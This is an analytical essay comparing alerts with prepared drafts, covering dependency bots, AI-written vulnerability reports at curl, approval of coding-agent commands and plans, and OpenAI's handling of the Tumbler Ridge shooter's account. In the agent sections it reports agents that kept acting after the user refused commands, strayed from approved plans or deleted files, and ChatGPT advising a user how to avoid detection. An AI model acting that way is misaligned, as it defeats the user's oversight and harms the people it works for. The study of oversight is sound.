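*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) studied 7,470 JavaScript projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Of these, 3,619 displayed a badge, a small image on the project's page that turned red when a dependency was out of date. Another 2,578 used Greenkeeper, a bot that opened a pull request for each new version of a package. The other 1,273 used neither.

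Projects with pull requests (drafts) upgraded their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects with no tool, and projects with badges (alerts) 1.4 times as often. Projects with pull requests therefore upgraded only about 14% more often than those with badges. The average time between updates was 85 days with pull requests, 113 with badges and 114 with no tool.

The prepared change may not explain all of that difference, because a pull request also sends the maintainer a notification, while a badge only appears on a page. But visitors see the badge too, and Mirhosseini and Parnin think public embarrassment is part of why it works.

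The prepared change was also tiny. Greenkeeper edited a version number in one file, for example from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5. If the new version behaved differently, the developer still had to find and rewrite the code that relied on the old behaviour. Many projects ran automatic tests on each pull request, and 24% of these failed.

Maintainers merged only about a third of the pull requests. In a survey of 62 developers, the main worries were that an update would break their code, that they would not understand its implications, and that adapting to it would take too much work. They worried least about checking whether new versions existed, which a badge does for them. They may have underestimated that problem. Mirhosseini and Parnin cite a study by Kula and colleagues in which 69% of the developers questioned did not know about security warnings affecting their projects.

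Developers also disliked the number of pull requests. When a package's author kept correcting a new release, they could get three to five in a row. One developer feared "too many darn notifications", and 54% preferred something passive, such as a badge or dashboard. However, only seven of the 62 developers came from the survey of Greenkeeper users, so most of these answers are about general experience with dependencies.

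Some merged updates were mistakes. Projects with pull requests reversed about one upgrade for every six they made, typically after two or three days. They reversed 10% more than projects with badges did. Subtracting these reversals hardly changes the comparison. Projects with pull requests still made 1.5 times as many upgrades, and projects with badges made 1.35 times as many.

### Projects that chose their own tools

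Maintainers chose whether to use a badge, a bot or nothing, and those who cared most about upgrades may have been the most likely to install a tool. Suppose that neither tool has any effect, and that careful maintainers upgrade a package six times while others upgrade it twice. If 70% of the projects with a bot have careful maintainers, compared with only 25% of the projects without a tool, the projects with a bot would average 4.8 upgrades and those without a tool would average three. The projects with a bot would then upgrade 1.6 times as often, the same ratio as in the study.

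Comparing pull requests with badges is fairer, because both groups had chosen a tool. They were also similarly popular, averaging 360 and 337 stars (a mark of interest from GitHub users), compared with 186 for projects with no tool. But a maintainer who installs a bot to propose changes may already intend to upgrade more often than one who puts up a badge, and that could easily account for a 14% difference.

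A study of Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, shows how maintainers' intentions can complicate the results. In *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, He, He and colleagues (2022) followed 613 JavaScript projects before and after they adopted it. The projects' dependencies were on average 74 days behind the latest versions 90 days before adoption, 49 days behind on the day of adoption, and 25 days behind 90 days after it. Because the average was falling about as fast before adoption, the later drop may not be due to Dependabot.

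The medians are more favourable to Dependabot. They fell only from 16 to 14 days before adoption, then to under four days afterwards. He and colleagues also estimated a sudden drop of about 31 days at adoption, beyond the existing trend. Dependabot probably helped, but some maintainers may have dealt with their old dependencies by hand in the same week they switched it on.

### What a merge shows

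Maintainers merge a larger share of Dependabot's pull requests, including those that fix known vulnerabilities, than they did of Greenkeeper's. In *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, Alfadel, Costa and colleagues (2021) studied an early version, Dependabot Preview, and found that maintainers merged 65% of 13,003 security fixes, usually within a day. In *Investigating the Resolution of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates*, Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues (2023) studied the version that GitHub later built into its site and found that maintainers merged 57% of 4,195 security fixes.

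| Study | Pull requests | Share merged | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirhosseini and Parnin | Greenkeeper, new versions | About a third | Bursts of releases led to several in a row |
| Alfadel and colleagues | Dependabot Preview, security fixes | 65% | The bot could merge its own |
| Mohayeji and colleagues | Dependabot, security fixes | 57% | GitHub switched the bot on automatically for some projects |
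| He and colleagues | Dependabot, new versions | 70% | Every project had merged at least ten |

Maintainers did not reject all the security fixes that they left unmerged. Alfadel and colleagues found that a newer pull request had replaced 51% of these fixes, and that somebody had already updated the package by hand in another 30% of cases. Only 3% had failed the project's tests.

A merge also doesn't prove that anyone checked the change. The early Dependabot could merge its own pull requests, and He and colleagues found that other software had merged about 8% of those in their sample. One developer told them, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests." In that case tests have replaced the person's approval, so the pull request is no longer a draft. That may be sensible for a project with thorough tests, because they run the same checks on every update, however many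 arrive.

Other developers used the drafts as alerts. They read the pull requests to learn what was out of date, then updated everything themselves in one go. These pull requests count as failures in a merge rate, even though they prompted the update.

Many maintainers may be deciding whether to use the bot at all rather than judging each fix. Mohayeji and colleagues found that, among projects that received five to ten security fixes, at least a quarter merged all of them and at least a quarter merged none.

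They also traced what happened to 4,978 vulnerabilities in these projects. Merging the bot's fix removed 53% of them, developers removed 30% by hand, and 16% remained. Half of the merges took place within a day, while half of the manual fixes took at least a month and a half. Maintainers probably merged the easy updates quickly and were left to do the hard ones by hand, so this gap probably overstates the time a ready-made fix saves. Maintainers cited a compatibility problem in 28% of the cases where they gave a reason for not merging a fix.

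### Fewer drafts, please

Dependabot lets maintainers choose how often it looks for updates and how many pull requests it can have open at once. Most projects that He and colleagues studied started with frequent updates and later tended to cut back. After the first 90 days, nearly two-thirds of maintainers' changes to the limit on open pull requests lowered it. Half of the 131 developers surveyed had adjusted the bot to make it less noisy.

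Of the 1,823 projects in the full sample, 206 (11.3%) dropped Dependabot. Only 27 explained why. Nine of these cited too many notifications, and seven cited the bot's inability to combine related updates. But 141 of the 206 moved to another bot or an automated process of their own, so most still used prepared updates.

Combining updates was also the feature developers requested most often. Automatic merging came third, just behind support for more package managers. One pull request with ten updates interrupts the maintainer once instead of ten times. But it is harder to check, and if the tests fail, the maintainer has to work out which update caused the failure.

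### The same analyser at a better moment

Facebook found that it could make alerts far more effective without preparing any fixes. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's experience with Infer, a program that looks for bugs by analysing code without running it. At first, Infer checked the whole Android app every night. Infer's developers reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the engineers who seemed best able to fix them, but the engineers fixed almost none.

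Inaccuracy was probably not the reason, because the Infer team thought more than 80% of the warnings were right. The team then had Infer comment on new code during code review, and the share of issues engineers fixed rose to over 70%, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same.

Facebook's engineers gave two explanations. Developers working from the nightly list had to put aside their current problem and recall the details of another one, and the warning might concern code they had never worked on, perhaps because the person who wrote it had left. During code review, the author already had the code in mind and expected to change it. Reordering the radiologists' reading list may have worked for a similar reason, since the warning affected a task they were about to do anyway.

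However, timing may not explain the whole increase, because the two sets of warnings differed. In review, Infer normally reports only problems that new code introduces, while the nightly list also covered old code. An engineer might reasonably leave alone a bug that has caused no trouble for years.

Developers can also fix a defect faster when the warning comes early. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that a fix can take minutes if engineers find the defect while writing the code, hours if they find it during review, and days once the code is in use.

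Dependabot's timing is closer to the nightly list's. It opens a pull request when a package changes, whatever the maintainer is working on. Some developers surveyed by Mirhosseini and Parnin preferred to review all their dependencies on a schedule, such as once a quarter. Drafts batched for that review might get more attention than the same drafts spread over three months, but a serious vulnerability can't wait that long.

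### AI-written reports at curl

AI systems can now find new vulnerabilities and write fixes for them, and open-source maintainers have to deal with the results. A well-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes accounts of the reports it receives. These accounts cover only one project and do not include a controlled comparison of reports with and without patches.

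At the start of 2026, the main problem was false reports. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026), curl received seven reports in 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability. On 1 February, the project stopped paying rewards for reports. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk had largely disappeared and about 15% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

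More accurate reports meant more work, because a maintainer can close a report about a function that doesn't exist but has to follow up a plausible one. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*, from May, describes spending almost all his days verifying claims, judging their importance and writing patches. He then announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports during July, to give the maintainers a holiday. By late October, about ten reports were arriving each day.

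Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that maintainers of several other widely used programs described a similar load, and that people sometimes report the same flaw several days running. If each report includes a patch, the maintainers may have to compare several fixes for one flaw.

On 5 November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code with AI sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. The project had signed up for the service. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

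| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the warnings, 11% identified a vulnerability and 91% identified a real problem of some kind. Vulnerabilities make more work for maintainers, who also have to publish an advisory and work out when the flaw first appeared. Whether a problem is classed as a vulnerability depends on the project's standards, and curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a minor vulnerability.

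Many of the reports came with patches. Some patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the reports arrived, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

The completely wrong report shows how a draft can be more dangerous than an alert. Ignoring the report did no harm, but applying its proposed fix would have replaced correct code in curl with code that had the reported vulnerability.

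### Whether an attached patch saves work

A ready-made patch saves little time if writing the fix takes much less time than assessing the report. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the problem. Suppose a maintainer spends six hours on the assessment and one hour on the fix. Even a patch that needed no checking would save only one of those seven hours.

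Imperfect patches could even add work, as imperfect draft replies did for doctors. If checking a patch takes 20 minutes and a usable one saves an hour of writing, checking patches saves time overall only if more than a third of them are usable.

A patch could also speed up the assessment, because it shows exactly which lines the AI system flagged as faulty. A reproducer (code or input that triggers the problem) probably helps more. The maintainer can run it to check whether the problem is real, and again after applying the patch to check whether the problem is gone. The second run does not show whether the patch has broken something else. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that AI-written reports now often include good reproducers, but run to hundreds of lines and are unreliable on whether a bug is a vulnerability. He would like submitters to begin with a short explanation of their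 own.

Maintainers have much less to assess in a Dependabot security fix than in an AI-written patch for a newly reported flaw. By the time Dependabot opens a pull request, other people have confirmed the flaw, written a fix and released it in a new version of the package. The maintainer mainly has to decide whether that version works with the rest of the program. When an AI-written patch arrives with a new report, nobody else has confirmed the flaw, and perhaps nobody has reviewed the code. Dependabot's high merge rates are therefore a poor guide to how many AI-written patches maintainers should accept.

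Finding flaws with AI can also cost far less than checking the results. Stenberg's slides include an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at an assumed half-hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, not including fixes. Curl's maintainers need much longer than half an hour for a report.

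People are also sending curl more AI-assisted pull requests of all kinds. In *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, Stenberg says that their quality varies and suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their AI agents have made. He gives no acceptance rate. curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at once, whether or not they use AI, to leave time to check each change properly. Dependabot's default limit is five, and one developer in the study by He and colleagues had lowered it to one.

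## Coding agents that ask permission for each step or for a plan

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a developer's own computer. The maintainers of curl judge an AI-written code change after somebody has submitted it, but a developer who uses a coding agent has to make decisions much earlier, often before the agent has changed anything.

A coding agent can ask the developer to approve a single command, such as one that installs a package or deletes a folder. It can also ask for approval of a plan that describes how it will do the whole task, including which files it will change and how it will test the result. The developer can accept the plan or send it back with comments. A plan is closer to a draft than a single-command prompt is, because the developer can read and correct it, but the developer is approving work that does not exist yet.

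Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 asked for approval while working. They describe a trade-off between protection and effort. A request such as "refactor the authentication module" can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file edit or command. A developer can stop the prompts by choosing "always allow", but the permission then also applies in situations the developer never considered.

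### What approval rates can show

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex and examine plans more closely. But the figures come from usage data, not an experiment, and the two requests involve very different decisions.

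Careful users could also produce the 97% approval rate. If 3% of commands were unwanted, someone who read every prompt and judged it correctly would approve the other 97%. Anthropic thinks most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A plan covers many steps, so it has more places to go wrong. Suppose that each step in a plan also has a 3% chance of being unwanted. A plan with 16 steps would then contain at least one unwanted step

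1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of the time. The number of steps is invented, but it shows that the same care with every step could produce both of Anthropic's figures.

Users can also reject a plan to ask for changes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers wrote plans with their agents over several rounds, asking, for example, why the code needed two classes. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) said that "the planning itself was the teaching". If users eventually accepted one plan per task, 39 rejections for every 61 acceptances would mean that they sent back about two plans for every three tasks. Sending plans back for changes is normal collaboration and involves reading them, but it is different from stopping something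 dangerous.

Many users have already switched off the prompts they find tedious. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or turned off permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The remaining prompts should therefore include fewer of the most routine commands, which makes the 97% more worrying.

Developers' accounts also suggest that many prompts get little attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeated the point of being faster, "because every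 10 seconds I have to click something".

About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This could be a sensible way to use limited attention, provided people can recognise a dangerous command at a glance.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic tested whether people notice such a command with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic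 made it the default for most individual and team users in August 2026.

With so many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. The setting is a bigger concern, because testers have little reason to protect files in a temporary environment. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they supervised agents much less closely on prototypes than on code that other people depend on, so developers at work might catch more than 13.6%. They might also catch fewer, because people often take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them, and dangerous commands in real work may be less obvious than the planted ones.

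Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study doesn't show whether a few people are vigilant or many people pay attention occasionally. The difference matters when an agent makes several dangerous requests. If everyone reads about one prompt in seven, a user has roughly a 52% chance of catching at least one of five dangerous commands. If 14% of people read everything and the rest read nothing, the chance stays at 14%. In the second case, a company could improve its oversight by choosing different reviewers.

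Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it would explain only a small share of the missed commands, because testers who stayed as alert as they were at the start would still have missed about 83%. Testers may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or never expected a prompt to matter.

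The decline may also depend partly on who saw the command late. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been more common among those who had already seen 50. Anthropic does not report how it chose the position of the dangerous command, how many testers saw it that late, or how often testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all prompts, so a late catch rate of 5% is only slightly better than refusing commands at random at that rate.

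Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the agent, and fewer interruptions let the agent work for longer. The announcement that contains the study also says that business customers who adopted the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests. This doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but an independent team should repeat the experiment with developers working on code they care about. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

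### Prompts that hide the danger

Some commands are hard to judge even when the user reads them carefully. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, the agent had caused confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or deleting personal documents. The others described demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses that had not yet caused damage.

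Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not give them enough information (some cases involved both). For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The prompt does not show the script's contents, so better-rested users would have approved it too.

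Inattention is only part of the problem in these reports. Errors by the AI model contributed to 168 cases, and weaknesses in the software that runs its commands contributed to 218. The reports can't show how often user review fails, because people seldom complain publicly after refusing a bad command.

### Rules written in advance

Users can avoid some prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a personal assistant, not a coding agent, through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were excessive, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

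One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model approved eight necessary actions and left the other ten to the participant. The third group first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked about every action | Asked about ten actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
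| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with rules stopped the fewest excessive actions, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until later. Of the 148 excessive actions the assistant carried out under the rules, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

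The approval rates in the last row are not fully comparable because participants who chose "never" saw no prompts for those actions, which left more permissive people in the count. But this cannot explain the difference in the row above, which includes every excessive action. Yan also added participants to the rules group later without random assignment, but the result was similar without them. People who have written a rule may feel that they have already dealt with the risk, though the experiment did not test this.

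Approving an excessive action was not always a mistake. In every group, more than 80% of the participants who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The task did not require the call, but many travellers would welcome it.

The decisions about private data are harder to defend. Every attempt to read it was excessive, so choosing "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, and of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 let the assistant read private messages. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. The two groups were different people, but it may also be easier to set a firm limit in a questionnaire than to keep to it during a task.

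### How often an agent should ask

An agent could stop for a check every few steps, instead of asking the user to approve every step or only a plan. In *When Should Users Check?*, presented at the CHI 2026 conference, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model for choosing when to stop. They first watched eight people supervise real agents. When the final result looked wrong, participants usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

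The model looks for the checks that minimise the total time this takes. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step i is right, and the next check comes after step j. With the same time costs for every step, the expected time still needed is

T(i, j) = C + P × B(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × D + K + (j − m + 1) × R + B(m − 1)],

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The symbols mean:

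- C is the time for one check.
- P is the chance that all the steps since i are right.
- F(m) is the chance that the first mistake is at step m.
- D is the time to inspect one step while looking for the mistake.
- K is the time to explain the correction.
- R is the time the agent needs to redo one step.
- B(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, with the best choice of later checks.

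Each check takes the user's time, but when checks are rare, the agent builds more work on a mistake before anyone finds it, which leaves more steps to inspect and redo.

One of the tasks in Zhou's later experiment had 12 steps, each with a 91% chance of being right and each taking ten seconds to redo. An extra check after step six saves redoing the last six steps whenever there is a mistake in the first six. The expected saving is

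(1 − 0.91⁶) × 60 ≈ 26 seconds.

If only the time spent redoing steps matters, the check is worthwhile when it takes less than 26 seconds. If the agent were right 99.5% of the time at each step, the check would save only about two seconds and would probably waste time overall. More reliable agents should therefore ask less often, at least when mistakes do no harm beyond lost time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents as they filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks at the points the model had chosen and once with a check only at the end. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Time fell by about 29% when the mistake came early but rose by 4.5% when it came late, because participants had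 found nothing in the earlier checks.

The experiment did not test approval of every step or of a plan, and none of the tasks involved coding. The model also assumes that people recognise a mistake whenever they check. In Zhou's preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. If people noticed only a third of the mistakes, the extra check in the example would save about nine seconds instead of 26.

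Counting only time is a more serious limitation for coding agents, because an agent that edits the wrong image can start again, but a coding agent may not be able to restore a deleted database. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### Whether fewer, larger approvals would help

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent has to follow a lot of rapidly changing information while doing their own work. They approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they gradually lose the skill they need to spot mistakes.

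Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work when training an agent, approvals from tired users could reward it for producing confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later reviews even weaker. They have not measured this effect.

People might review more carefully if agents asked them less often and showed them something worth reading. Zhong and colleagues built a system on this principle. It holds an agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user reviews them together at the end. It interrupts earlier only for sensitive actions, such as reading a secret key, which nobody can undo. The user sees which files the agent changed, not just the name of a command.

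Approving one plan instead of 50 commands could reduce a developer's fatigue, but it would not restore the practice lost when an agent writes the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a study in which coding agents helped people finish an initial task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they later extended the code without the agent. Chess students who could ask for the best move also learned less. Developers who revise the agent's plan may still keep some design skills in use.

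In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of prompts almost in half did not make people stricter. Participants asked about ten actions approved 46% of the excessive ones, compared with 40% among those asked about all 18. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, and the remaining prompts contained no more information than before.

A plan contains more information than a request to approve a single step, especially about the agent's goal. In 76 of the cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files it should have archived. A user might notice a wrong goal in a plan. In 27 cases, the agent used a tool incorrectly, and in one of these a badly quoted command wiped an entire drive. A user could not have seen that error in a plan that said "remove temporary files".

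Rejecting a plan can also rule out a whole approach, but an agent that is refused permission to run one command can look for another way to get the same result. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

An agent may also depart from a plan after the user accepts it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on the plan when they reviewed finished work, and treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what happened in between. A developer who works this way carefully reviews the plan instead of the code.

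Reviewing all of an agent's work at the end becomes difficult when the agent writes a lot of code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a practitioner whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they adopted coding agents. A reviewer could give each line less attention when approving that much code at once than when approving it in 50 small steps.

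Even so, plans would not have to be very good to beat the prompts in Anthropic's study. Let s be the share of dangerous steps that are visible in the plan, and d the share of those that the reviewer notices. Used alone, plans catch more than prompts do if

s × d > 13.6%.

If half of the dangerous steps are visible, reviewers need to notice only a little over a quarter of them. A developer could also approve a plan first and then answer prompts only for commands that can't be undone.

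Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this reply. They recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before asking for a review, but they think users also need breaks, regular practice without AI and planted errors that test their attention. Researchers could also use planted errors to help settle the argument about form. If they randomly put the same dangerous step in either a plan or a permission prompt, they could compare how often developers catch it, which Anthropic's 97% and 39% figures don't measure.

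## Warnings about dangerous people, from AI companies to the police

When a chatbot company's software detects a user who may be planning violence, the company's staff have to decide whether to warn the police, because the company can do little itself to protect the people at risk. Those people are strangers, whereas a developer who approves a dangerous command mostly puts their own files at risk.

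The evidence here comes from incidents and from what companies have published about their procedures. It shows where particular warnings stopped or went wrong, but does not compare an alert with a drafted referral.

### The Tumbler Ridge warning

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees reviewed the account and the company banned it, but nobody told the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and an educator at the local secondary school, before killing herself.

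OpenAI confirmed its part in these events about two weeks later, in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had considered both whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The letter does not mention any disagreement, but The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, does. About a dozen employees discussed the account, where Van Rootselaar had described gun violence over several days. Some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, and the managers decided against it.

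| Step | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software detected a breach of OpenAI's rules | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Review | Staff considered a ban and a police referral | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Debate | About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to tell the police | Newspaper report |
| Decision | OpenAI banned the account and made no referral | Confirmed by OpenAI |
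| Second account | OpenAI found it only after the killer's name was public | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Responsibility | OpenAI had a duty to warn the police | Alleged in lawsuits |

Many of the hospital alerts failed because staff ignored them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people read the alert, and some took it very seriously. Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, called the outcome "fundamentally a human error", according to Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*.

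The ban did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based partly on her chat history, reports that she quickly moved to a second account. There she discussed firearms, explosives and mass shootings until February, and ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid another flag. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return did not detect her. Banning her without reporting her may therefore have made her harder to monitor.

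The lawsuits allege more than has been confirmed. Victims' families have filed seven. On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Sharma (2026) counts eight untested claims under California law and notes that no court has applied the alleged duty to warn to an AI company. The province sued without seeing the full evidence. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the chats, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. In November, after losing an election, she asked the incoming government to continue the case, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

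Nobody can say whether a report in June would have prevented the killings. Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) reports that local police already knew of other worrying behaviour. A report from OpenAI might have made them look again, or they might simply have filed it. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an American accused of giving Van Rootselaar advice and money during the six months before the attack, who has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is correct, that help began around August 2025, so police who visited her in June would have found no trace of it.

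### What "credible and imminent" meant

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that a referral had required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter instead uses the phrase "credible and imminent planning", which sounds narrower because a person can be dangerous without having described a plan.

The letter doesn't define "credible" or "imminent". In ordinary use, a threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if they may do so soon. The requirement of imminence suits a threat to attack somebody tonight better than an attack that takes months to prepare. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the flag, so a reviewer could have understood every message correctly and still decided that nothing was imminent.

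OpenAI set the threshold itself. Under Canadian privacy law, companies "may" tell the authorities about a risk of significant harm but are not required to, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. O'Leary said that reviewers could now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. But OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still sets the test as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company therefore seems to have changed the evidence it requires more than the test.

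O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account under the new rules. That may be true, but the company reached this view knowing how the case ended. The claim would be more convincing if reviewers applied the new criteria to old files they did not recognise and referred the dangerous users but not most of the others.

How high the threshold should be depends on the harm of each mistake, as it did for unchecked alarms, but also on what the police can do. If p is the chance that a user will attack, k the chance that a report would prevent it, L the harm of the attack and C the harm of a needless police visit, a report does more good than harm when

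p × k × L > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose an attack is 5,000 times as bad as a needless police visit and a report would prevent one attack in five. A report is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is more than about one in 1,000. Few people would call a risk that small "credible and imminent", so on these invented figures OpenAI's test was much too strict.

That does not mean a company should report everyone who talks about violence. Suppose its software flags 100,000 accounts a year and ten of the users are planning attacks. If the company reports them all, only 0.01% of the reports concern someone planning an attack, which is well below the threshold. If reviewers can pick out eight of the ten attackers while also reporting 1% of the other users, the company sends about 1,008 reports, and about 0.8% of them concern attackers. That is enough to justify the reports, even though more than 99%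 of them concern people who were not planning an attack.

The calculation changes if the police cannot handle 1,008 reports. If they give each one a short visit and prevent only one attack in 50, a report is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is at least about 1%, and the same reports no longer qualify. YouTube made a similar point to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in 2024. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that a company representative said YouTube removes so much hate speech that reporting every case would be impractical. This is a weaker argument against reporting apparent plans to attack a school, because they are far rarer than hate speech.

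Police may also know something that makes a weak warning stronger. Suppose the chats alone suggest a 0.8% chance of an attack, and the police have a record of behaviour that is five times as common among attackers as among other flagged users. That record raises the chance to about 4%. The company doesn't have the record, so only the police can do this calculation, and they need the company's report to do it.

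OpenAI (2026) has a separate policy for government requests that lets it release data without a court order if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. This helps only when the police already suspect that there is an account worth asking about.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement does not break the figure down by place or outcome, or give figures for earlier quarters. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) also points out the lack of a baseline.

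According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said that OpenAI had typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police. At the latest rate, it would refer more than 800 a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times as many. The two figures may not count the same things, and growing use of ChatGPT could account for some of the rise. But a difference this large suggests that the company now refers cases it would not have referred before.

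The number of referrals does not show whether OpenAI is referring the right people. To show that, it would have to report how many referrals led police to find a real danger, and how many people it did not refer later hurt somebody. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data on the second half of 2026 and some anonymised examples.

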